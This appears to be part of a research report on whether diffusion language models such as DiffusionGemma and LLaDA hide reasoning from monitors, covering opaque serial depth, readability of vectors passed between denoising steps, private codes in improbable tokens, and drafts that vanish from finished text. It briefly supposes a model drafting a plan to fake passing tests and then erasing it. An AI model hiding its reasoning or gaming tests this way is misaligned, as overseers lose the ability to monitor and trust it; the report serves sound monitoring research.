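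*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a similar speed-up is possible for every regular language. A regular language is any pattern that a device with fixed memory can check by reading the text once. For a text of N symbols, the diffusion model needs about log N denoising steps and a canvas of about N symbols, while a chain of thought needs a number of steps proportional to N on problems like the cups.

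In the example with the cups, the diffusion model writes about as many intermediate results as the chain of thought does. Its ten steps put 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 of them on the canvas. They would look more like a table than an explanation, but a patient reader could check every one.

The model has to write so much because each token holds little information. Svete and Sabharwal compare masked diffusion with a looped transformer that has blank positions to work in and carries vectors from one loop to the next. The two can solve essentially the same problems in the same number of steps, but to match the looped model, their diffusion model uses D times as many positions, where D is the number of entries in each vector. It writes out as tokens across the canvas the work that the looped model does with nothing readable in between.

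Most complexity theorists believe that some problems are inherently sequential, so parallel work can't make them much faster. Svete and Sabharwal include linear programming (finding the best solution under linear constraints) among their examples, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning when actions have uncertain results. If the theorists are right, a masked diffusion model would have to solve the hardest cases step by step, much like a chain of thought, and put readable tokens on the canvas along the way.

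A diffusion model can carry out a circuit in less space if it can erase or overwrite its tokens. Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, calculate how much space it needs. Their method stores the result of every gate if filled positions stay fixed, but only about one layer of the circuit at a time if the model can erase results it no longer needs. The table applies their formulas to a circuit with 100 layers of 50 gates, where each token holds one bit.

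| Type of model | Steps | Length of the finished text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, with a chain of thought | About 5,000 | About 5,000 |
| Masked diffusion with fixed positions | 100 | 5,000 |
| Masked diffusion that can blank out tokens again | 101 | 114 |
| Diffusion that can overwrite tokens | 101 | 57 |

In the last row, the user sees about one token for every 100 results in the circuit. A developer with the saved canvases could still read all the results, and the opaque serial depth is one forward pass in every row. Depth therefore indicates how much a developer could miss, but it can badly understate how much a user would miss.

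The ability to overwrite tokens matters even more when the canvas has a fixed size. The speed-up that Svete and Sabharwal prove needs a canvas that grows with the problem. *LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with small blocks of fixed size, basic masked diffusion is limited to the same broad class of problems as an autoregressive model when both take only a few steps. A model that can overwrite tokens can solve problems believed to be outside that class by revising a canvas of the same size many times. An autoregressive model can also solve those problems if it writes enough, but then its working stays in the text.

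Developers also have practical reasons to allow rewriting. Zhou and colleagues designed a model that keeps its main text fixed but has a rewritable draft beside it. The model revises the draft several times before it adds tokens to the main text. The researchers trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models this way and, for comparison, trained the same models with standard masked diffusion on the same data. Across eight math, coding and science benchmarks, the models with a draft scored 11.4 and 7.7 points higher on average. The finished text doesn't include the discarded drafts, but a developer could save them because they consist of tokens.

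The possible speed-ups are less certain in practice than the limits. A proof that no network of a certain kind can solve a problem in a few steps also applies to trained models, but a proof that some network can solve it doesn't mean training will find that network. Svete and Sabharwal assume a model that chooses perfectly which positions to fill, and suspect transformers would have trouble learning this. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* finds that current masked diffusion models still trail autoregressive models of similar size, mainly because filling positions in parallel weakens the connections between tokens.

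### How DiffusionGemma generates a canvas

DiffusionGemma can rewrite any token, and it also passes vectors between steps. Engels and colleagues describe the procedure in detail:

1. The model processes the prompt once and stores the resulting keys and values. It fills the canvas with random tokens and sets every self-conditioning vector to zero.
2. At each position, a small network transforms the vector from the previous step. The model adds the result to the token's embedding, which is the vector that represents the token at the input.
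3. The transformer processes the whole canvas and produces a score for each token in the vocabulary at each position.
4. The model divides the scores by a temperature that moves from 0.8 to 0.4 over the steps, then converts them to probabilities. It uses these to compute new self-conditioning vectors and to draw a candidate token for each position.
5. It keeps the candidates about which it is most certain and replaces the others with new random tokens. Then it returns to the second stage.

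Lower temperatures widen the gap between more likely and less likely tokens. If one token is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 2.4 times as likely at 0.8 and 5.7 times as likely at 0.4.

The formula for the self-conditioning vectors is

S = softmax(ℓ / τ) · W,

where ℓ stands for the scores, τ is the temperature, and W is a table with the embedding of every token. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. At each position, the vector is therefore an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by probability. If the model gives "forty-eight" a probability of 70% and "sixteen" 30%, then

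s = 0.7 × embedding("forty-eight") + 0.3 × embedding("sixteen").

To decide which candidates to keep, the model calculates the entropy at each position, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability. It accepts candidates in order of increasing entropy, as long as the accepted entropies, excluding the largest, add up to at most 0.1. For example, if five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.2 and 1.5, the model accepts the first four, because 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.09. Accepting the fifth would add 0.2 to the sum and exceed the limit. The model always accepts at least one token, but it can reverse any acceptance at the next step, when it applies the rule to the whole canvas again.

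The loop can run for up to 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, when the predictions have stopped changing and little uncertainty is left. The model then outputs the most likely token at each position.

The vectors can matter most where the canvas contains the least information. If the model's probabilities are split 70–30 between "forty-eight" and "sixteen", it will probably be too uncertain to accept either, so it puts a random token such as "lamp" in that position. The vector still carries the split to the next step. A developer who saved only the canvases would see "lamp" and could not tell that the model had nearly worked out the answer.

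### How deep DiffusionGemma is

The longest unreadable chain in DiffusionGemma covers only one denoising step if the self-conditioning vectors count as readable, and every step on the canvas if they don't. Engels and colleagues calculated its depth both ways for a text of about 256,000 tokens, using software from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. For the case with unreadable vectors, they used the maximum of 48 steps. The rows for 12 and 16 steps are this report's estimates.

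| Model | Steps in the longest unreadable chain | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | One forward pass | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 1 | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 12 | About 160,400 | 7.6 times |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 16 | About 210,100 | 9.9 times |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 48 | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

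The estimates come from the two figures that Engels and colleagues give for DiffusionGemma. These differ by 584,445, which is exactly 12,435 for each of the 47 additional steps. Subtracting one step from 23,571 leaves a fixed part of 11,136. If every step adds the same amount, the depth is

11,136 + 12,435 × number of steps.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the usual depth may be about a third of the maximum, which fits these estimates.

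The estimates may still be too low. Each denoising step runs almost the same network as Gemma 4, so 12 to 16 steps might be expected to give 12 to 16 times the depth. But the software may overstate Gemma 4's depth by more than it overstates that of each denoising step. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few specialized parts of the network. To do this, it sorts the tokens and later restores their order. The software counts the sorting as depth, although it contributes nothing to the reasoning, and sorting 256,000 tokens takes more steps than sorting the 256 on a canvas. The sorting also helps explain why the model's figure is well above the 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, which has more layers of ordinary computation but no experts to sort tokens for.

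The chain ends when a canvas is finished, because the next canvas starts with its vectors at zero. So a longer chain of thought doesn't make DiffusionGemma deeper in this sense. A larger canvas might make it deeper if the model needed more steps to fill it.

### Redwood's stricter measure

Sheffield and colleagues also measure the longest unreadable path through a circuit, but they use a fixed rule to decide what counts as readable. Their measure is called NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". A state ends a path only if it meets three conditions:

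- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, by imitating it in pretraining.
- The state contains only tokens that got their meanings from that training, apart from a few special tokens with a clear function.
- No later change makes the model treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

They also rule out training methods that send corrections backward through the state from later parts of the network. Such methods could gradually reshape the state into whatever form works best for those later parts, whether or not people can still understand it.

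The canvases in LLaDA and Dream meet these conditions, so both models count as shallow. DiffusionGemma's vectors fail the second condition, because a 70–30 mixture of two embeddings isn't a token. Continuous diffusion fails it as well, since its intermediate states are noisy vectors. In both cases, depth grows with the number of denoising steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a very similar case, autoregressive models that pass on a mixture of likely tokens instead of choosing one. They count the mixtures as readable because they are still made of tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. They admit that a mixture can hold vastly more information than a single token, but cite evidence that only a few lines of reasoning matter in practice. This argument doesn't fully apply to DiffusionGemma, which has extra parameters for processing its vectors and had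 to learn to use them.

Engels and colleagues instead test experimentally whether a few readable tokens can replace the information in each vector without making the model perform worse. Sheffield and colleagues consider this kind of work worthwhile but doubt that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and they expect it to become less effective as models grow.

The numbers from the two methods aren't directly comparable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, while Sheffield and colleagues calculate 1,954 because their gates can do more in one step. Ratios within one method are more useful. Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of ordinary models to grow by a factor of about 1.22 per year if current trends continue. If DiffusionGemma's vectors really are opaque, switching to its design would immediately increase depth by a factor of 7.6 to 9.9,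 which would take ordinary models ten or eleven years at that rate.

But a large depth doesn't always mean a large capacity for hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues found that one routine in DeepSeek-V4-Pro adds 12,200 steps to the model's depth, even though each run of the routine only rescales 16 numbers. They regard this as a flaw in their measure. Some of DiffusionGemma's additional depth may also add little capacity for hidden reasoning, for instance if most steps only settle the wording.

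Sheffield and colleagues' optional limit on how much text a forward pass can produce would make even LLaDA more suspect. It is hard to say whether such a limit should count the tokens a pass can change or the tokens it finishes. DiffusionGemma can change 256 tokens in every pass, but it takes 12 to 16 passes to finish a canvas, an average of 16 to 21 finished tokens per pass. That is about a sentence, which Sheffield and colleagues consider acceptable.

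Sheffield and colleagues also discuss making a limit on information the only condition for counting as shallow, which would remove the need to judge how a model was trained. Diffusion models would then count as deep, while a model that reasoned in invented symbols would count as shallow as long as it wrote them one at a time. A developer could get around a simple limit by having one pass work out thousands of tokens and store them, then releasing them one by one in later passes that compute almost nothing. Sheffield and colleagues suggest limiting the total information passed on as a share of total computation.

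The main disagreement is whether to judge a state by how the model produced it or by whether people can read it. NLS depth, which takes the first approach, would still be high for DiffusionGemma if someone showed that every vector was perfectly readable, and still be low for LLaDA if reinforcement learning had turned its canvases into gibberish. Experiments on readability avoid both mistakes for the model they examine, but Engels and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for models with different training or a different design.

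NLS depth is more useful when a developer must choose an architecture before training a much more capable model, because there is no model to test yet. For DiffusionGemma itself, the experiments are better evidence, because they can show whether its true depth is closer to 1.1 or 10 times Gemma 4's.

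## Can the vectors passed between denoising steps be read?

If people can read DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors, the model's longest unreadable calculation is about as long as Gemma 4's. Engels and colleagues tested this by reducing each vector to a few ordinary tokens. The model did just as well on standard benchmarks, which is good evidence that it doesn't usually depend on anything unreadable in the vectors. It is less clear whether the tokens always mean what they appear to mean, or whether the method would work on a larger or differently trained model.

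### Why the vectors might be readable

Most vectors inside a neural network can point in any direction, which may not correspond to a word. The self-conditioning vectors are more constrained because each is a weighted average of token embeddings. For example, the earlier mixture of "forty-eight" and "sixteen" can naturally be read as a guess between two numbers.

To get this reading, Engels and colleagues used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model ends every forward pass by turning its last vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that final operation to a vector from elsewhere in the network and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The list can be misleading for a vector from the middle of the network, because the remaining layers would have changed the vector before the model turned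 it into words. Engels and colleagues struggled to make the lens work well on DiffusionGemma's middle layers. The self-conditioning vectors don't have this problem, because the model builds them from the same probabilities that the lens displays.

However, the list covers the whole vocabulary, which has 262,000 tokens according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), and every token gets some probability. A model could give "forty-eight" 95% and use tiny differences among the other tokens' probabilities as a private code. So knowing that the vector is a mixture of words isn't enough, and someone also has to check whether the improbable words matter.

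### Keeping only a few tokens

An ablation removes part of a model's computation to find out what depends on it. Engels and colleagues ran two ablations, each at every position and every denoising step. One kept only the k most probable tokens in each vector, and the other kept only the tokens with a probability above a cutoff p. Both left the kept tokens' probabilities unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the other tokens.

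Suppose the model gives "forty-eight" 70%, "sixteen" 25%, and divides the last 5% unevenly among everything else. With k = 2, the vector becomes

s′ = 0.70 × embedding("forty-eight") + 0.25 × embedding("sixteen") + 0.05 × (average of all other embeddings).

Each of the other tokens now has a probability of about 0.00002%. The average in the last term is nearly the same at every position, so the term carries only the total leftover probability, and any code hidden in the improbable tokens is lost.

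Engels, McDougall and colleagues acknowledge in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* that their label "top p" for the second version is confusing. In ordinary text generation, top-p means keeping the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p, so a lower p is stricter. Here p is a cutoff applied to each token's probability, so a higher p is stricter.

The benchmarks were Natural2Code and LiveCodeBench for programming, problems based on the AMC, AIME and International Mathematical Olympiad for math, and GPQA for graduate-level science. The model could write out its reasoning on all of them. Keeping either eight tokens per position or every token above 3% probability was enough to match the unmodified model's scores. Tighter restrictions tended to lower them. With the 3% cutoff, no position can keep more than 33 tokens, and a position where the model is confident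 keeps only one.

The ablation may exaggerate how much the model relies on the rest of the vector. DiffusionGemma was not trained on vectors whose remainder is spread evenly, so some of the damage at tighter settings could come from the unfamiliar input.

The result also calls for caution. Benchmark scores are averages, so the ablation could still do serious harm on particular problems. Engels and colleagues list finding such problems as an open question. They also left the probabilities of the kept tokens exact. Eight tokens with precise probabilities can carry much more information than eight tokens alone, so a stricter test would round the probabilities as well.

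An ablation also shows what a model can work without, which may differ from what it normally uses. A developer could avoid this problem by leaving the filter on permanently, so that only what it keeps can pass between steps. This might have no downside. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* suggests keeping only the top k tokens in the sampling step for an unrelated purpose, serving many users faster, and says the effect on quality should be negligible.

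Training may explain why the model still performs so well. In Google DeepMind's published recipe for adapting DiffusionGemma to new tasks, half of the training examples have their self-conditioning vectors set to zero. A model trained this way must learn to restore text from the canvas alone. If the original training did the same, the model would have learned to use the vectors without depending on them completely.

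### What the remaining tokens are

Even if eight tokens can stand in for a vector, those tokens may not make sense. To test this, Engels and colleagues had DiffusionGemma answer 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Each answer had at most 1,024 tokens, or four canvases, and the model used all 48 denoising steps on each canvas. At every step and position, they compared the tokens that would survive each filter with the finished text.

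They put each token into the first category that fitted. The examples below imagine position 6 of "Four packs of twelve make forty-eight pens."

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | The token that ends up in this position | forty-eight |
| Adjacent token | A token that ends up within ten positions | twelve |
| Similar to final | Close in meaning to the token that ends up here | forty-seven |
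| Similar to adjacent | Close in meaning to a token that ends up nearby | pencils |
| Other | None of the above | lamp |

A token counted as close in meaning if it was among the 50 nearest to the final token in the embedding table of Gemma 4 31B, a larger model in the same family.

With the 3% cutoff, more than 85% of the tokens fell into the first four categories even at the earliest steps, when the canvas is mostly noise. Most of what passes between steps therefore seems to be guesses about the text that will appear at or near that position.

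The definitions are broad, but not enough to make the result trivial. A position has at most 21 final tokens in its window, each with 50 neighbors, so at most 1,071 tokens, or about 0.4% of the vocabulary, can count as explained. A private code made of arbitrary tokens would be classified almost entirely as "Other", though common tokens such as commas and "the" could still match something nearby by chance.

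The top-8 filter looks much worse, particularly at late steps, where it leaves many tokens in "Other". At those steps the model may give 99.9% probability to one token at a position, but the filter keeps seven more, which share the remaining 0.1% and are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues don't dismiss these tokens, because they could still carry hidden reasoning if the filter lets them through. But the model scored just as well with the 3% cutoff, which removes them, so its benchmark performance evidently didn't depend on them.

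Engels and colleagues point out that the leftover tokens at early steps may still be readable, either as guesses at another phrasing of the sentence or as intermediate results the model is using. An intermediate result that never reaches the finished text is the most valuable thing for someone monitoring a model to find, but this classification would often put it in "Other".

A revealing word could also be put in a category that sounds harmless. In the pens example, "sixteen" might count as similar to "forty-eight" because both are number words, although it reveals a different calculation. The study is therefore better evidence that the vectors contain recognizable words than that the finished text includes everything in the vectors.

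### Getting by with one token per position

Other researchers later repeated the ablation and found that under the tightest restrictions, the model often got stuck repeating the same token and never reached an answer. They suspected the sampler, which decides which tokens to keep at each step, and replaced it with a gentler one.

| Setting | Default | Gentler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum denoising steps | 48 | 96 |
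| Temperature, start to end | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy limit for accepting tokens | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The lower entropy limit makes the model commit to tokens more slowly. In the earlier five-position example, the default sampler accepts four tokens, while the gentler one would accept only two. With these settings, the repetition largely disappeared, and the model performed well even when each vector kept only its most probable token.

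This model is known to repeat itself when it has few denoising steps. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a version from before the last stage of training that often got stuck in loops when limited to 48 steps. On one science question, it worked out the right answer, checked it three more times, and then wrote closing parentheses until it ran out of space. The final version still gets stuck in loops, but rarely. It is therefore plausible that tight truncation makes this repetition worse and that the lost points don't represent lost reasoning.

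The explanation could also be that more steps give the model more chances to recompute what the truncation removed. However, extra steps alone don't seem to help the intact model much. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* finds diminishing returns beyond 48 steps. Under either explanation, the model can solve these problems while passing on at most one guess per position, provided it has enough steps.

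If the vectors still count as unreadable and each step adds the same depth as before, doubling the number of steps to 96 would raise DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth to about 1.2 million, or 57 times Gemma 4's. If the single tokens count as readable, the depth remains that of one step, regardless of the number of steps.

Redwood Research's rule would probably still count the truncated model as deep. Sheffield and colleagues don't accept a state as readable if the model adds the embeddings of several tokens, because such sums don't occur as inputs when a model is trained on text. DiffusionGemma still adds the vector to the embedding of the token on the canvas, even when only one token is left in the vector.

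A monitor that needed fewer tokens would take less compute to run. A canvas that takes 16 steps produces 32,768 candidates for 256 tokens of finished text at eight candidates per position, and 4,096 at one. Engels and colleagues warn that a monitor reading these candidates would need much longer prompts, and they haven't built one for regular use.

### When the less likely tokens matter

The researchers who repeated the ablation also searched for tasks in which the model uses the less probable tokens, and found two. In one, the model had to pick a letter from A to W and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. DiffusionGemma consistently chose G and J. While it was settling on G, its vector also gave some probability to other starting letters.

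The researchers paused the model partway through and raised the probability of a different starting letter, keeping it below that of G. When they raised H, the answer position switched from J to K one step later. Raising other letters mostly had the matching effect. When they raised several at once, the probabilities of all the matching answers rose more often than chance would predict.

The model can therefore apply a simple rule to several candidates at once, including ones it is not about to write. This wouldn't be visible on the canvas, and keeping only the top token would prevent it. But the ability seems narrow. Moving three places along the alphabet is especially easy to do on a mixture. If the network represents the letters as points on a circle, one rotation moves all of them. The researchers found no significant effect when the task involved multiplication or absolute values, and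 they couldn't easily find other tasks that worked.

In the letter experiment, the researchers changed the vectors, but in the other case the model used a less likely option on its own. The prompt asked for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words are the same in reverse order. For the first few steps the canvas read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which isn't a palindrome. Then it switched to "All for one and one for all", which is. The second sentence began with almost no probability and gained weight in the vectors over several steps before it replaced the first. When the researchers removed its tokens from the vectors early enough, the switch never happened.

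A developer who saved only the canvases would see one sentence suddenly replaced by another, but the saved probabilities would show the second sentence before it appeared. For this reason the researchers still consider the vectors readable. In both cases a vector held several options at once, but each option was an ordinary letter or word whose weight anyone could look up.

They found no case in which the model did substantial reasoning in a vector that people couldn't read, and they take this as some evidence that such reasoning is hard for a model to learn. The evidence is modest because they searched by hand and in short tasks. A model with a stronger incentive to use its vectors might learn to do more of this reasoning.

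### Do tools built for Gemma 4 still work?

Reading the state between denoising steps doesn't explain what happens within each step, just as reading a chain of thought doesn't explain what happens within each forward pass. There are other tools for studying the computation within a step, but most were developed on autoregressive models. The same researchers checked whether these tools still work on DiffusionGemma.

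At first sight they might not. The vectors inside the two models look increasingly different in later layers, partly because of the additional training and partly because attention in DiffusionGemma runs in both directions across the canvas. In practice three tools largely survived:

- A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a concept in a model's vectors, for instance whether a text is clickbait. The researchers trained probes for 56 concepts on Gemma 4, and these mostly worked on DiffusionGemma without retraining.
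- A steering direction is a vector that pushes a model's output toward some quality when added to its middle layers. They calculated directions for 11 concepts, such as happiness. A judge who didn't know which text was which could usually tell when a direction taken from Gemma 4 had been added to DiffusionGemma.
- The Jacobian lens is a relative of the logit lens. It estimates how a vector in a middle layer affects the final layer on average, and only then converts the result into tokens. A lens fitted to one model mostly found the expected intermediate concepts in the other.

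The last result is encouraging because the ordinary logit lens worked poorly on the middle layers. In one example, the Jacobian lens showed a planned rhyme a line before it appeared, much as Anthropic's researchers found in Claude. The lens also sometimes showed a number or letter at a position before the one where the text mentions it. An autoregressive model could do this only by planning ahead, because its earlier positions can't draw on later ones. In DiffusionGemma they can, so someone tracing a calculation has to check both earlier and later positions.

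The tools probably transfer because DiffusionGemma started from Gemma 4's weights and then received less than a tenth as much training as Gemma 4 had, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. It can still write one token at a time. These results might not hold for a diffusion model trained from scratch, such as LLaDA, but developers may well prefer to convert an existing model because it is cheaper.

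### Could the tokens be misleading?

A vector can translate into clear words and still play a different role from the one those words suggest. Engels and colleagues say their argument is "not airtight" for this reason. They think readers are more likely to mistake deceptive reasoning for something harmless when the words come from a translated vector than when they come from an ordinary chain of thought, though that can be unfaithful too.

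Sheffield and colleagues give a more specific version of this worry. In pretraining, a token means that this word comes next in a text, whereas a mixture of embeddings means that the model gives certain weights to several possible words. They argue that the meaning would have changed even if the mixture exactly matched the embedding of a single word.

The letter experiment is the best evidence against this, because it tested what a token does as well as what it looks like. Raising H made K more likely, as one would expect if "H" in the vector meant the letter H. The palindrome experiment is consistent with this interpretation. But both are toy tasks, and neither gave the model any reason to conceal what it was doing.

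The WildChat study provides less evidence about this problem, because it checked only whether tokens resembled the finished text. A model could signal to its next step by choosing between "big" and "large", and either word would pass the check. Nothing suggests that DiffusionGemma does this. A more demanding test would be to train a copy of the model to plan something during the denoising steps and keep it out of the answer, then see whether someone reading the top tokens could detect the plan. Engels and colleagues propose building such models.

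Even if the tokens accurately represent each step, they don't show how one step led to the next. Engels and colleagues call the ability to understand a snapshot of the computation "variable transparency", and the ability to reconstruct the process from the snapshots "algorithmic transparency". The ablation is evidence about variable transparency. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites their work as evidence that DiffusionGemma preserves algorithmic transparency, but Engels and colleagues think the model has less of it than comparable autoregressive models.

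### Will this work on larger models?

Sheffield and colleagues predict that reading vectors will become less effective as models grow. They also expect interpretability to be harder on models that can do a lot of hidden serial reasoning, whose reasoning is likely to be less human. Such a model might follow several lines of thought at once or use concepts that have no name. They think interpretability research is too immature to replace chain-of-thought monitoring, and will remain so for some time.

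These experiments cover only one diffusion model, with about 25 billion parameters, so they provide no direct evidence of how scale affects readability. The letter and palindrome experiments show a small model processing more than one line of reasoning at once. Those lines were made of ordinary words, so having several at once doesn't by itself make a vector unreadable. Concepts without names would be a bigger problem, because the top tokens would at best approximate them.

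How developers train these models may matter as much as how large they are. DiffusionGemma's last training stage included reinforcement learning, and its vectors were still readable afterward. But that stage also trained the model to finish in fewer steps, which made it more confident in its predictions. A confident model puts nearly all the probability on a few tokens, which leaves little room in the vector for other information. Training for speed may therefore have helped make the vectors readable. A developer who rewarded only correct answers and allowed any number of steps would lose that benefit. Engels and colleagues list large amounts of such reinforcement learning among the changes that could make future models much more opaque.

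They also partly credit DiffusionGemma's design. The model must convert its state into token probabilities before passing it on, which keeps the vectors close to the embeddings of real words. A model that passed on the raw vector from its last layer wouldn't have this constraint, and its most probable tokens might leave out most of what the vector contained.

Sheffield and colleagues have good reason to doubt that reading the vectors this way could fully replace a chain of thought. It doesn't have to in DiffusionGemma, because the vectors reset with each canvas, so a monitor needs them only for what happens within a single canvas. The monitor would depend on them far more if the canvas were much larger.

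## Does the finished text show how the answer was reached?

The finished text may not explain the answer, even if every intermediate state is readable. It doesn't show when each part settled, so reasoning printed above an answer may have been written after it. If the model can overwrite tokens, the text may also leave out a draft that the model relied on. Engels and colleagues note that an autoregressive model writes in order, so a reader knows which words already existed when the model chose each new one. With a diffusion model, the reader knows only that the text on earlier canvases already existed, and most of the experiments below used replies short enough to fit on one canvas.

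### Reasoning out of order

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At the fourth denoising step, its top guess was 9. Over the next three steps, it finished the reasoning further down the canvas, where it worked out the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8 with much higher confidence.

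The finished text is legible and has full coverage, because it contains all the reasoning needed to get 8. The hidden order even counts in the model's favor, because DiffusionGemma's answer changed as its reasoning filled in. An autoregressive model that wrote the same text without a chain of thought would have chosen the number first and justified it afterward. But the user doesn't see the 9 in the discarded draft. That is the right count if 400 itself is included, so seeing it might have alerted the user to an ambiguity in the question. An autoregressive model that reasoned first might have written 9 and then corrected itself in the text.

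Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, measured how much this freedom helps. They hid a few numbers in a long passage and asked each model to put the numbers into a formula. When they asked for the answer before the reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 91.8% to 29.4%, while LLaDA's fell only from 69.0% to 57.3%. Dream was less robust than LLaDA on grade-school math, perhaps because it started out as an autoregressive model.

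Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma sometimes settled on an answer and the words around it before the reasoning was complete, and then couldn't easily change them. This was common when a different answer would have shifted all the following words by one position.

Code also comes out of order. When asked for a Python function to find the longest contiguous subarray in a list, DiffusionGemma wrote the function's name and outline first, then the main loop, and last the variables and comments that appear above the loop. It did the same on many coding prompts. This doesn't reduce coverage, since every line is still there, and human programmers often work this way too. But a comment above a line of code reads like the plan for that line, when the model may have added it later as a description. A developer following the drafts also has to read the code in a different order from the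 page, which makes it somewhat less legible.

### Drafts that disappear

One of the cases in Engels and colleagues does affect coverage. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. As an illustration, take a sequence that starts with 2 and 1, where each term is the sum of the two before it:

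| Term | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Finished text | 2 | 1 | Gold | 4 | 7 | 11 |

DiffusionGemma needs the 3 to get 4 and 7, but the 3 can't appear in the finished text. When it succeeded, it often put a 3 on the canvas, used it to work out the later terms, and replaced it with "Gold" once those terms had settled. Sometimes it never replaced the 3, and "Gold" remained its second or third guess.

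The loss is small here, because anyone who has seen the prompt can turn "Gold" back into 3. The same mechanism could hide something a reader couldn't reconstruct. For example, a model might draft the comment "these tests can't pass, so return the expected values", write code to match, and replace the comment with a harmless one. Nothing suggests that DiffusionGemma does this, but the digit example shows that a draft can shape the rest of a canvas and then disappear.

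An autoregressive model would probably have had to write the 3 somewhere. Engels and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, can't do the task without a chain of thought. So a user who sees only the finished text misses a step that an autoregressive model would have shown, though a developer with the saved canvases can still see it. How often this happens is still unknown.

Other drafts are hard to follow because they mix several possibilities, which Engels and colleagues call smearing. When DiffusionGemma was writing a description of a function that checks brackets, the word "bracket" was predictable early on but its position wasn't, so the model gave the word some probability at many neighboring positions. Smearing didn't occur when the model continued a Collatz sequence, where each number depends on the one before it and the model can't predict far ahead.

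Whole sequences can smear too. In the squares example, the third step held a roughly equal mixture of two versions of the reply. One had a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The other had a one-digit answer, so every word after it was one position earlier. By the next step, only the one-digit version was left.

Smearing harms the legibility of the saved states more than the coverage of the finished text. Someone can read the candidates at each position and still not know which belong together. Two candidates at each of ten positions give 1,024 possible combinations, and perhaps only two are sentences the model was developing. Engels and colleagues find smearing somewhat concerning because it would let a model develop several lines of text at once. The versions in their examples differed only in spacing, but the competing palindromes described earlier were different sentences.

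### Answers that settle before the reasoning

A model can also reach its answer first and fill in the reasoning afterward. The finished text may be legible and have full coverage, since it can contain valid reasoning that leads to the answer. But it isn't faithful, because the model didn't reach the answer that way.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, recorded when the right answer first became LLaDA 8B's top guess on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, counting only replies that ended up containing that answer. When the model kept its most confident tokens, as is usual, and filled blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, the right answer had become the top guess by a quarter of the way through decoding in 7.9% of these replies and by halfway in 24.2%. When the model instead kept random tokens across the whole canvas, the figures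 were 88.5% and 97.2%.

These numbers overstate how much of the written reasoning played no part in reaching the answer. Halfway through decoding, about half of the text is already on the canvas, and the correct guess may depend on it. The figures from a quarter of the way through are better evidence, but they range from 7.9% to 88.5% across decoding methods, so the early answers are partly due to the settings. Adding the word "Answer:" near the end of the canvas alone raised the 7.9% figure to 59.7%.

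Li and colleagues use the effect to save time. Their method measures the model's confidence in its answer and, once that is high enough, fills all the remaining blanks in a single step. This cuts the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 with little loss of accuracy. Any reasoning filled in during that last step comes too late to influence the answer, so a developer who adopted the method for speed would also get more reasoning text that played no part in producing the answer.

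In basic masked diffusion, a filled position is permanent, unlike a top guess, which can still change. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) recorded when positions became permanent. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, LLaDA 8B with a canvas of 512 positions typically fixed its answer 23% of the way through generation and the middle token of its reasoning at 50%. In 73.9% of replies, it fixed the answer before most of the reasoning printed above it.

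The table gives the typical share of the reasoning that each model filled in after the answer.

| Canvas size | LLaDA 8B | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 84% | 2% |
| 512 | 77% | 80% | 2% |
| 1,024 | 2% | 6% | 1% |

Dream hardly does this, perhaps because it began as an autoregressive model, though the models differ in other ways too. But when the researchers reserved one position at the end for a multiple-choice answer, Dream filled it within the first 1% of the steps. The format of a reply can therefore matter as much as the model.

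Asking LLaDA for reasoning doesn't stop it from settling the answer first. On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share of replies in which it did so from 15.9% to 24.5%.

Yeom and colleagues warn against treating an early answer as a guess. Each denoising step is a full forward pass over the whole question, so an answer fixed after several steps may depend on much computation that was never written to the canvas. But settling early does seem to cause errors. When the team let LLaDA fill only the 16 positions starting at the leftmost blank, its accuracy on MATH-500 with 512 positions rose from 27.5% to 35.6%. On GSM8K, with a prompt that didn't explicitly ask for step-by-step reasoning, the restriction corrected 59.5% of the wrong replies in which the answer had come first and 16.4% of the other wrong replies.

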